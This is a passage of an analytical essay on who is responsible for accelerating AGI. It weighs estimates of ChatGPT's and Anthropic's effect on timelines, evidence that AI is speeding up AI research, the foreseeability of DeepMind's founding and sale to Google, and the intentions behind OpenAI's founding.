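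Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president, replied that releasing a product earlier does not bring AGI forward by the same amount. Suppose OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few months later but GPT-4 on the same date. Research and scaling would have continued in the meantime, and the companies that mattered most already had enough money to work at nearly full speed. GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it came out.

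Karnofsky described two ways a launch might affect investment. If investors need time to react, an earlier launch brings all later investment forward. If they respond to how capable the visible systems are, they will invest about as much after GPT-4 whether or not ChatGPT came first. He guessed the truth lay in between. He added that an earlier launch also draws policymakers' attention sooner, which partly offsets the harm.

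Karnofsky seems right that a product date has to be converted into an AGI date. If a quarter of Campos's three to five months carried over, AGI would come about three to five weeks earlier, close to Christiano's figure for ChatGPT. But the quarter is invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the true fraction. Tyre's estimate also lacks this conversion, since he dates a product and then describes OpenAI as having used up three to seven years of the timeline to AGI.

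| Who | Act | Estimate | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days | AGI |
| Christiano | Release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | AGI |
| Habryka | Release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | AGI |
| Campos | Existence of Anthropic, over about nine months | 3–5 months | AGI, judged mostly from product dates |
| Tyre | OpenAI's bet on scaling and RLHF | 3–7 years | A product like ChatGPT |

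The smallest estimate is Christiano's wild guess that he personally sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over three or four years, which amounts to a few days. He still placed himself among the hundred people who had accelerated AI the most, though not among the top ten. A ranking can therefore make an act sound much worse, or much better, than its effect on the timeline does.

### Can acceleration leave more time to prepare?

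Tyre did have an argument for carrying his estimate over to AGI. It relies on two deliberately oversimplified models of what holds AI back.

In the compute-limited model, the date AGI arrives depends only on when computing becomes cheap enough, so OpenAI can't change it. Training large models early only shows the world sooner what is coming and gives safety researchers something to study. OpenAI's work on capabilities is therefore purely beneficial in this model.

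In the insight-limited model, progress depends on researchers making a series of discoveries, roughly in order, and the price of computing is irrelevant. Each discovery made early brings AGI closer. Under this model, OpenAI deserves no credit for getting the public's attention, since somebody else would have done that anyway on reaching the same step, and OpenAI has only shortened the time left before AGI. Tyre thought the real world was closer to this model, and so judged OpenAI mostly harmful.

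The two models may describe different periods. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled in 2024 that in about 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. The GPT-3 paper changed this by showing that a larger model of the same kind would be better at many practical tasks. If he is right, the value of scaling was an insight, and OpenAI's discovery of it turned a field short of ideas into one short of computing power. The insight-limited model would then be right for judging GPT-3, and the compute-limited model would fit many later releases better.

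Kaj Sotala, another contributor to the forum, questioned whether the years OpenAI took off the timeline would have helped safety research much. Safety researchers had often imagined AGI as something like a conventional computer program, and language models turned out to be very different. He thought most safety research done before anyone understood such models would have been a dead end. If so, the useful time to prepare began when language models appeared.

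Whether a decision did harm or good can depend on how its effect is measured. Suppose, as an invented example, that useful language models appear in 2020 and AGI in 2035 with OpenAI, but in 2027 and 2037 without it. OpenAI has then brought AGI forward by two years, but researchers have 15 years to study language models instead of ten. OpenAI did harm if we measure by the date of AGI, but good if we measure by usable preparation time.

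The example assumes that getting language models earlier widens the gap between them and AGI, but it may not. Language models attract money and talent because they are useful, so AGI might follow them after about the same interval whenever they appear. In that case OpenAI gave researchers no extra time between language models and AGI, and took away time they could have used before language models appeared. Sotala may also underrate the value of that earlier time. Even if the research had led nowhere, the field could have trained more people and governments could have built up some expertise.

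The overhang argument gives a reason to expect a wider gap. An overhang is a stock of unused potential, such as cheap chips that nobody has yet used to train large models. If developers hold back while the stock builds up, whoever finally scales up can do so very suddenly, so slowing AI now means faster and more abrupt progress later. Christiano made this point about both RLHF and scaling. He would rather that the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, since a developer already spending that much has less room to speed up. He also expected most useful safety work to happen once systems were close to being dangerous, so he thought it important that this stage not pass too quickly. He guessed that such effects cancelled out most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

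The argument holds only if the stock of chips grows at much the same rate whether or not anyone uses it, but demand for AI has helped to pay for new chips and data centres. The thousandfold growth since 2022 that Second Thoughts describes came after GPT-3, so early scaling did not use up an overhang and leave only gradual growth to follow. It may have persuaded companies to build far more capacity than they otherwise would have, in which case OpenAI both started the scale-up earlier and made its later stages faster. Defenders can reply that a scale-up beginning in 2027 would have been faster still, though nobody can test this.

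The sign of the effect depends on what limits progress, whether the gap between language models and AGI is fixed, and whether chips pile up unused. Critics who count only lost years are assuming answers to all three questions, and anyone who accelerates AI and then appeals to the overhang argument has to defend their own answers.

### A changed forecast is not a changed date

Expected dates for AGI moved much earlier after ChatGPT's launch, but the size of that shift is not necessarily the amount of acceleration. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) compared surveys of AI researchers from before and after the launch. In 2022, the researchers gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In the October 2023 survey, the date was 2047. The forecast had moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, after moving by only about a year between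 2016 and 2022.

ChatGPT did not bring AGI 13 years closer. When a doctor tells a patient that she will recover in May rather than December, the news changes what she expects but doesn't make her recover faster. Much of what researchers learned from ChatGPT was about abilities that language models already had. They also saw GPT-4 and much other progress between the surveys, so ChatGPT explains only part of the change in their forecast.

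These forecasts also depend heavily on the wording of the question. When respondents to the 2023 survey were asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, the 50% date was 2116. Two questions that sound much alike thus produced dates 69 years apart, about five times the shift between the surveys. A difference between surveys therefore shows a shift in opinion only if similar people answered the same question.

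A forecast can change without anyone speeding up AI development. Ryan Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that he would radically shorten his timelines if he came to believe the claim in the title, which he thought very unlikely. If he had come to believe it, his expected date would have moved because he had learned something about Anthropic, not because of anything Anthropic did that day.

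Forecasts still matter to the race. A company that suddenly expects AGI in ten years instead of thirty may hurry, and so may its rivals. ChatGPT could therefore have changed the date partly by changing beliefs. The 13 years might help explain how the launch caused acceleration, but they can't be used to measure it.

### Do early speed-ups compound?

Campos expected an early release to bring AGI forward by at least as long as the release was early, partly because AI would help to build better AI. Karnofsky could not see why bringing several steps forward by three months would bring the end point forward by more than three months.

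*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) provides some evidence about how much AI helps with AI research. Staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and the report draws on internal data and about fifteen interviews. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

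The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the growth in scores since October 2025 at 1.9 times the previous pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Many of the tasks have clear answers, unlike much real research. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

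METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts AI's share below 50%. It uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour includes work done by AI and compute is the computing power available for experiments. If AI doubles effective labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the pace, Anthropic would also have to double its compute, so AI's help alone would account for about 46% of the increase.

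But Tadepalli expects more compute because AI makes it worth buying. More productive researchers have more ideas to test. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its staff more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. As with ChatGPT, the estimate depends on the alternative chosen. AI's share of the acceleration is smaller if we remove only its help and leave the chips in place than if we also remove everything that followed from the help.

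On either account, AI is now speeding up AI research considerably. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It doesn't follow that the effect of OpenAI's early push also compounded, so that a few months gained in 2020 have since grown into years.

Suppose the pace of research depends only on how capable AI already is. If someone brings the field to a certain level three months early, it will reach every later level three months early as well. Because progress near the end is so fast, AI may eventually be far more capable on a given date than it would otherwise have been, but it will still be only three months ahead. In this case Karnofsky is right, and Campos's minimum is also the maximum.

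The head start shrinks if the pace depends partly on things with their own schedule, such as new power stations. For example, if the pace doubles on a fixed date, three months' worth of extra progress will save only six weeks at the end. METR's finding that AI itself causes most of the acceleration makes this shrinkage less likely, while Tadepalli's emphasis on compute makes it more plausible.

A head start grows only if the act also makes the field permanently faster, perhaps by drawing in rivals and investors. Even this effect is smaller when AGI is near. A 2% speedup in research saves nearly five months on a twenty-year project but only about five weeks on a five-year one.

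A fixed head start shortens the period before ChatGPT. If every step after ChatGPT happens three months early, the intervals between those steps stay the same. Christiano made a related point in his own defence, arguing that not much work to reduce AI risk was being done in any given week of 2018. By contrast, an act that speeds up the later stages leaves researchers less time when they have dangerous systems to study and need that time most.

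### Which estimates later events can test

An estimate of how much ChatGPT accelerated AGI compares the date AGI arrives with the date it would have arrived without ChatGPT. We will never observe the second date, but later events are evidence about some of the estimate's assumptions.

Campos's argument depended on AI becoming useful in AI research. METR's evidence supports that, but not his claim that the original months would multiply. The growth in computing capacity counts against treating ChatGPT's effect as a one-off $10 billion of investment, because investment did not return to its old path after a year, but it doesn't show how much of the growth would have happened anyway. Tyre's estimate of three to seven years remains almost untested. It was about how long anyone else would have taken to find out that scaling worked, so the speed with which Meta and xAI caught up doesn't test it.

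The estimate for Anthropic has probably changed most with time. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that he had worried more about the company's effect on the race in mid-2022, before ChatGPT made any further acceleration less significant. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* similarly argues that Anthropic's founding probably shortened timelines significantly, but that its continued presence shortens them only a little, mainly by pressing OpenAI to release products with less care. The argument assumes that fairly little of Anthropic's research leaks to its rivals. Anthropic evidently considers such leaks worth preventing, since it told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

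## Foreseeability: the founding of DeepMind and its sale to Google

People who brought AGI forward may still have an excuse if they could not have known they would. This excuse is usually hard to check because few people write down what they expect their work to lead to. But Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, gave his predictions about AI in a public interview in 2011, including a warning about an arms race. He and his colleagues sold the company to Google in January 2014.

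### What counts as foreseeable

A result was foreseeable for someone if a reasonable person with the same evidence at the time would have expected it or seen a serious chance of it. Timpe's *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* starts from a similar condition, proposed by the philosopher Manuel Vargas, that we are responsible for an outcome only if we could reasonably have foreseen it at some suitable earlier time.

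What people could have foreseen may differ from what they did foresee. A founder who never thinks about competitors may still have had plenty of evidence that they would appear. It may also differ from what a rare expert could have worked out. If only a handful of specialists in 2010 could have predicted a race to build AGI, DeepMind's landlord has an excuse that those specialists lack, because their evidence includes their specialist knowledge. Someone who actually predicted a result can hardly use the excuse that most people wouldn't have.

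A person can be to blame for an unlikely result. Someone who throws a rock off the Empire State Building may be lucky and hit nobody, but is to blame if it hits a passer-by. But almost anything we do might somehow end in disaster, so a bare possibility is not enough for blame. Timpe proposes that the worse the harm, the less likely it has to be. He imagines two jugglers in a busy train station who are equally likely to drop something. Alvin juggles watches borrowed from passers-by, and Bertha juggles glass vials of mustard gas. Bertha ought to think much harder about what happens if she drops one.

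An AGI company is more like Bertha. Suppose a founder in 2010 sees a 5% chance that the new company will set off a race, and thinks a race would add one percentage point to the risk that AI kills everyone. Founding the company then adds 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000, to that risk. With nearly seven billion people alive, this is an expected loss of roughly 3.5 million lives, so the low probability of a race is a poor excuse for ignoring it. But the same founder might also see a 10% chance that a careful company will lower the risk by one point, which would make the expected gain twice the loss. People who foresee a harm are therefore obliged to weigh it, but not always to stop.

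Philosophers also disagree about how much detail someone has to foresee to be responsible for an outcome. Vargas describes Jeff, who at 15 decides to become a jerk because he thinks it will impress girls. It works, and he stays that way. Decades later, as a middle manager, he lays off some long-standing employees in a needlessly cruel way. Vargas argues that no 15-year-old could have foreseen this. John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Jeff didn't need to foresee the company, the day or even the layoffs. They think it is enough that he could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly.

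This reply seems right, but we could abuse it by describing a result so vaguely ("something might go wrong") that anyone could have foreseen it. A sensible limit is to ask whether foreseeing the vaguer result would have called for the same precautions as foreseeing the specific one. A founder who expects rivals to hurry has reason to be discreet about progress, to seek agreements with other laboratories and to be careful about selling the company. None of these precautions depends on knowing that the rivals will train language models. The size of the race matters more, because it affects how much a founder should give up to avoid it.

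### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be physically unable to avoid a pedestrian who steps into the road. We still blame the driver, because he freely chose to get drunk and anyone could see where that might lead. Philosophers call this tracing. The blame for what someone could not control or foresee at the time rests on an earlier point when they could. Tracing also applies to ignorance. A student who goes to a party instead of studying can't excuse a bad exam by saying, truthfully, that he didn't know the answers.

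Tracing only works if there was such an earlier point. Vargas suspects that there often wasn't, and that philosophers who rely on tracing will have to excuse many people who seem clearly to blame. Timpe thinks these cases are rarer, partly because people can be at fault for what they failed to find out. He suggests that people might count as culpably ignorant only if most others in relevantly similar circumstances would have known. This test is hard to apply to DeepMind's founders, because hardly anyone else was in similar circumstances.

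Timpe also argues that ignorance does not excuse people who would have done the same thing had they known. He adapts an example from Aquinas in which an archer who plans to murder his enemy mistakes him for a deer and kills him. The archer would have shot even if he had recognized his enemy, so Timpe holds him responsible for the death. By this standard, ignorance does not excuse founders who would have gone ahead even if they had known that a race would follow. The standard is harsh, and one might prefer to blame the archer for wanting to kill and regard the death as an accident.

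### A company to build AGI

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. They were open about their aim of building AGI. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis faltered on a stage near San Francisco that August before announcing that he would talk about ways to build it.

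His hesitation is understandable. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that few people were interested in AI at the time, because half a century of research had produced nothing remotely close to a human brain. Legg told TIME that he often brought up AGI and its risks to see how people reacted, since many found such talk "completely bonkers".

DeepMind's founders found funding through the Singularity Summit, which millicosm's *Book Review* calls a convention for believers. There, Legg introduced Hassabis to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the dangers of AI, and Yudkowsky introduced them to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million). Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026) puts their stake at nearly half of the company.

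About two years later Hassabis had lunch with Elon Musk at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars in case of disaster on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

In his 2011 interview, Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018 and a 50% chance by 2028. According to NZEDGE's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist*, he also called AI the "number 1 risk for this century". He was unsure how likely human extinction was soon after human-level AI, and said it might be 5% or 50%. He thought too few people were aware of the risk, but he also feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start "some kind of arms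 race".

Legg's warning is very clear, but it is limited as evidence against the founding of DeepMind. He gave it the year after the company began, so it doesn't prove what he expected in 2010. He also did not say that DeepMind itself might cause the panic.

Still, others had already written about the basic idea. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, discussed the claim that competition between countries would defeat attempts to slow AI down. In April 2011, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that an arms race could lead states to accept a high risk of disaster, and that whoever was least careful about the danger would be more likely to take the lead. They wrote about states, but it didn't take a specialist to extend the argument to companies. A reader asked in the comments whether a corporate arms race deserved consideration too.

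A typical AI researcher in 2010 would nevertheless have seen little danger of a race. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had the impression that AI developers were not necessarily aware of the safety problem (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Researchers who expected DeepMind to fail would also have had no reason to think anyone would race it. Suppose that visible progress towards AGI at DeepMind would have a 50% chance of setting off a race. A sceptic who gives DeepMind one chance in a thousand of making such progress then puts the chance of a race at 0.05%, while a founder who gives it one chance in ten puts it at 5%.

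The founders can't rely on the sceptics' estimate, because they raised money on the basis that the sceptics were wrong. Someone who thinks AGI is close enough to justify starting a company should also think it is close enough to attract competitors.

DeepMind's founders had a much better excuse for not foreseeing what the race would be about. Asked in an interview what would show that human-level AI was near, Legg suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception. DeepMind later built a system that taught itself Atari games. According to Huxiu, Hassabis doubted for years that language models could lead to AGI because he thought language was too detached from the physical world. If Hassabis, one of the best-informed people in the field, still underrated language models after OpenAI had begun to build them, it is unreasonable to expect anyone to have predicted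 a race over them in 2010.

The founders' defence is that one careful team might make a race unnecessary. Metz and colleagues report that the founders believed their understanding of the risks made them uniquely able to protect the world. When later asked about the apparent contradiction, Suleyman said the goal was to reduce the dangers, not to stop the technology. Huxiu reports that Hassabis presented DeepMind to Musk as a Manhattan Project, with himself as Oppenheimer.

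If so, he chose a poor comparison. As Shulman and Armstrong pointed out in 2011, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb only four years after the United States, with considerable help from spies in the Manhattan Project. A project can avoid competitors only if nobody else learns that it is worth copying. DeepMind could not keep this quiet, because it had to persuade rich investors that AGI was possible and important. The lunch at SpaceX, for example, gave Musk both a reason to invest and something new to fear.

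### Selling to Google

By the end of 2012, DeepMind was competing with larger companies for AI researchers. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton and two students had shown that a neural network could recognise objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. Hinton responded by holding an auction for the three of them, and Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid. Huxiu reports that DeepMind bid $10 million when it had raised only $12 million in total. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million so that his team could go to Google.

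Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. After the auction he decided he had no choice but to sell. Money was also getting harder to find. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, reports that Thiel had given up on further investment by late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012, but it is evidence that at least one of DeepMind's investors already thought the field was becoming crowded.

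Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. The founders required that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered the founders more money for themselves but refused these conditions. Google accepted them and paid about $650 million, although in the week after the sale NZEDGE put the price at about $500 million.

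Hassabis seems to have had alternatives to selling to Google. According to Huxiu, DeepMind raised another $25 million in 2013, more than half of it from a representative of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, and Musk proposed that Tesla or SpaceX buy the company instead. But Hassabis was tired of raising money. Larry Page, then head of Google, asked him why he didn't use the resources Google already had, if his goal was AGI and not running a business. This was a good argument for selling, but it suggests that Hassabis chose a faster route over a slower one. An independent DeepMind might well have fallen behind, though, and then been unable to set an example for others.

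Much of what we know about Hassabis's motives comes from Mallaby, who spoke with him for more than thirty hours, according to CFR, the think tank where Mallaby is a senior fellow. These conversations are a good source for how Hassabis now understands his decision, but a weaker one for what he could foresee in 2013, since hindsight affects memory. The auction, the rival bids and Legg's interview are more reliable evidence of what he could foresee because they happened before the sale.

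The sale is much harder to excuse than the founding because its effect on rival companies was easier to foresee. Hassabis had bid against three large companies for Hinton's team and watched the price rise beyond what he could afford. He had then seen two large companies compete for DeepMind. Legg had named panic among large companies as a likely cause of an arms race, and Armstrong and colleagues had published a formal model of AI races in October 2013, three months before the sale. Even without that model, the founders could easily have seen that if Google bought the leading AGI company, the firms that had just lost out would want something similar.

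The answer for each step depends on which result we have in mind:

| Result | At the founding in 2010 | At the sale in January 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else hurries to build AGI because DeepMind might succeed | Foreseeable for the founders, but not for most AI researchers | Foreseeable for anyone who had followed the bidding and took AGI seriously |
| Google's rivals spend heavily on AI to keep up with it | Hard to foresee | Clearly foreseeable |
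| A DeepMind investor helps to found a competitor | Hard to foresee | A real possibility, since Musk opposed the sale |
| Companies race to train ever larger language models | Not foreseeable | Not foreseeable, except perhaps by a rare expert |

### Was this the start of the race?

Millicosm thinks so, and describes DeepMind's founders as the team that "would inaugurate the AI race". There is a good case for this. They took a goal that most researchers found embarrassing and made it the declared purpose of a company. By selling to Google, they gave that goal the backing of one of the richest companies in the world. On Huxiu's figures, investors had put about $37 million into DeepMind by the end of 2013, and Google paid almost 18 times that amount for it. DeepMind also alarmed other people. Musk later co-founded OpenAI largely in response. Huxiu reports that Zuckerberg, after Hassabis turned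 him down, immediately recruited the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun to set up a laboratory at Facebook.

The counterargument is that the competition had begun without DeepMind. Neither Hinton's results nor Baidu's offer depended on the company. Google was at least interested in AGI by May 2011, when Tallinn referred to its "lead AGI developer", though one man's description of a colleague's job is limited evidence. LeCun's laboratory at Facebook opened at the end of 2013, before the public knew of the sale, so it can't have been a response to the announcement. Losing the negotiations for DeepMind may have made Zuckerberg move faster, but he had wanted to buy an AI laboratory since at least 2012.

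Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate competition over deep learning from competition over AGI. Companies bid for Hinton's team because neural networks had suddenly become good at tasks like recognising images, which is valuable to search engines and social networks. They could want the team without fearing that a rival would build a machine able to do almost any intellectual work. The bidding would have continued if DeepMind had never existed, and it would have made better chips and more researchers available to anyone who later wanted to build AGI.

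DeepMind added the goal of building AGI and was the first credible company for others to fear. There was no race yet in 2010, because DeepMind had no competitors. The sale to Google is a better candidate for the act that started one. Before the sale, someone who worried about DeepMind could invest in it, as Musk did. Afterwards, anyone who didn't trust Google with AGI had to persuade Google to change or build a competitor.

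### The promised oversight

The founders did try to give such people a reason to trust Google. According to 1843 magazine, as summarised by 9to5Google, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. It prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and it gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind ever created.

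The agreement was remarkable on paper, since few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars and agree to hand the most valuable result to somebody else. But the founders could have seen when they signed that the board's power over AGI would begin only once AGI existed, too late to prevent the damage a race does while companies are deciding how quickly to scale up and how much testing to skip. The agreement as reported also did nothing to reassure Facebook or Baidu, which had no seat on the board and no way to check that Google was keeping its word.

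Google made this worse by not revealing who sat on the board. Within two weeks of the sale, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board* what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on one. They wondered whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction, and whether the deal was connected to the seven robotics companies Google had bought in a single month. A safeguard that leaves outsiders guessing may alarm them more than no safeguard would.

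The board first met in August 2015, about 19 months after the sale, at SpaceX. Hassabis had invited Musk to join, and Musk helped launch a competitor before the end of the year. Huxiu reports that Hassabis and Google came to regret the invitation. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would give them more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

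After that, DeepMind moved closer to Google. In April 2023, with ChatGPT threatening its search business, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive and became chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs daily operations and oversees Google's Gemini models, answers directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

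Tracing matters most in this history. By 2023 Hassabis probably could not have stopped Google from racing OpenAI, so if he is to blame for that inability, the blame must trace back to the sale. He knew what he was giving up by selling, because he had told his own staff for years why independence mattered. In his favour, he took precautions, and he and his co-founders turned down a larger payment to get them. He is less like the drunk driver than like someone who gives his car keys to a friend before the first drink, although Google, the friend in this case, had a great deal to gain from the car being driven.

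Tracing may be unnecessary, though. According to Huxiu, Hassabis welcomed the merger and was eager to lead the fight against OpenAI. Someone who races willingly in 2023 is responsible for doing so, whatever he could have foreseen in 2014. On Timpe's view, Hassabis's ignorance would also be no excuse if he would have founded DeepMind even knowing what would follow. His enthusiasm in 2023 is weak evidence that he would have, because OpenAI was already ahead by then, and a person can think it right to compete in a race that he would never have wanted to begin.

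## Good intentions: the founding of OpenAI and of Anthropic

In December 2015 Elon Musk and Sam Altman announced OpenAI, which Musk saw as a counterweight to Google and its new subsidiary DeepMind. In July 2026 he told The Economist that creating it had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention", according to the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He counted Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, among those effects. If he is right, people who feared what AI might do helped it arrive sooner, even if they meant well.

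### Intending a result and foreseeing it

People intend a result if they want it for itself or as a means to something else. They merely foresee it if they expect it but would be happy to do without it. Philosophers often illustrate the difference with two pilots in a just war. One bombs a weapons factory, knowing the blast will kill some people who live nearby. The other bombs the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrendering. If the civilians survived, the first pilot would be relieved, but the second would have failed. Many people think only the first raid could be justified.

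The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, generalises this view. It permits an act with a good and a bad effect if the act is not wrong in itself, the agent intends only the good effect, and the bad effect is not the means to the good one. The good effect must also be important enough to justify the bad one (the proportionality condition). For example, destroying a factory that makes ten rifles a week doesn't justify killing a hundred people who live nearby, even if the pilot who bombs it sincerely regrets their deaths. Many versions add that the agent must try to keep the harm small, even if that requires some sacrifice.

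A good aim can reduce blame even when the harm is out of proportion. Suppose a man rushing an injured friend to hospital drives through a red light and hits a cyclist. He is less to blame than a joyrider, because he was trying to help someone. But we would still ask whether the friend was as badly hurt as he thought, whether he could have called an ambulance, and whether he looked before crossing. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that knowing someone's intentions generally helps us judge the person more than it helps us judge whether the act was permissible. On that view, we can think better of OpenAI's founders for their motives and still conclude that they shouldn't have founded it.

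Acceleration may have been more than the side effect Musk suggests it was. *OpenAI Email Archives* (Habryka 2024) collects emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost definitely could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI. Beating Google meant building AGI sooner than Google otherwise would have, so the founders planned to race. They did not want the danger that comes from hurrying, and would presumably have been delighted if Google had given up. This clears them of intending the harm, but they still had to show that the danger was worth accepting.

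### The case for a counterweight

The founders never set out their argument formally, but it went roughly as follows:

1. Google was close to having a monopoly on advanced AI.
2. A monopoly on AGI would be very dangerous.
3. A second laboratory, open and run as a non-profit, would reduce that danger.
4. The new laboratory would not provoke a race that did more harm than the monopoly.

Google was clearly ahead. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks. Facebook's laboratory had 15,000–20,000, and OpenAI had 600. But Google had to compete for staff. Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding members about $1.25 million a year, and Apple was offering researchers $550,000. Before the launch, Musk himself worried that OpenAI would look hopeless compared with what Google "or Facebook" was spending.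 The claim that Google had a near-monopoly is more plausible if it concerns only AGI, since few other companies were openly trying to build it, but being almost the only company trying did not give Google control over AGI.

Musk also seems to have overestimated DeepMind. In February 2016 he wrote that its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two to three years. Sutskever replied that nobody could build AI yet, because researchers lacked key ideas. Musk thought it "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". This may be good advice for a company that wants to win, but if every company follows it, they will all race even when none of them is close to building AI.

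The argument that a monopoly would be dangerous is easier to defend. A dictator with AGI might be impossible to remove, and the founders worried especially about Larry Page and Hassabis. Berger (2023) reports in *Elon Musk has regrets about ChatGPT, saying he’s a ‘huge idiot’* that Musk quarreled with Page, whom Musk considered careless about AI safety. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in 2017 that they shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

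Six days after OpenAI's launch, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that its founders were worrying about the wrong thing. He argues that if AI improves slowly, competitors and governments will have time to restrain a monopolist, as they did with Microsoft. If it improves suddenly, the urgent problem is whether anyone can control it. He imagines a Dr. Good, who would test an AI for years before switching it on, and a Dr. Amoral, who would switch it on at once. If Dr. Good publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it, so the most careless person determines how soon the AI is switched on. A monopoly would be most frightening if AI improved suddenly and still obeyed its owner, but in that case nobody should publish research that would-be tyrants could use.

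Alexander is probably too confident about governments, since a company with a long lead in AI could gain considerable influence over the officials meant to restrain it. His view that rule by Google would be bad, but not on the scale of human extinction, is harder to answer. Suppose OpenAI's existence cuts the chance of a lasting tyranny from 10% to 5% but adds three percentage points to the chance of extinction. Founding OpenAI is then worthwhile only if extinction is less than about 1.7 times as bad as tyranny.

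### An open non-profit

On the day it launched, OpenAI (2015) promised that it would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. About three weeks later, an unnamed correspondent sent Alexander's essay to Musk and asked for his counterarguments. Sutskever replied that OpenAI would share less as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

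Sutskever's reply answers the concern about Dr. Amoral, but it gives up much of what was supposed to make OpenAI different from Google. The founders, however, had not promised unconditional openness. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn 2015) reproduces the announcement with the hope that AI will be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely", although the copy on OpenAI's website now lacks the word "safely".

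Openness could also strengthen Google. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, warned Musk in January 2018 that if a laboratory could not compete with Google, publishing its research might make things worse, because Google could easily copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale. Sutskever had already reported that DeepMind was using one of OpenAI's algorithms.

The non-profit did not last long in its original form. Musk had suggested a standard company with a parallel non-profit before the launch, and by 2017 the founders thought they needed far more money for computing. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk then demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive. OpenAI published this account while he was suing it, but the emails largely support it. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure would let him become a dictator if he chose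 to, which they had founded OpenAI to prevent. Altman testified at the 2026 trial that Musk had said control might pass to Musk's children when he died (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

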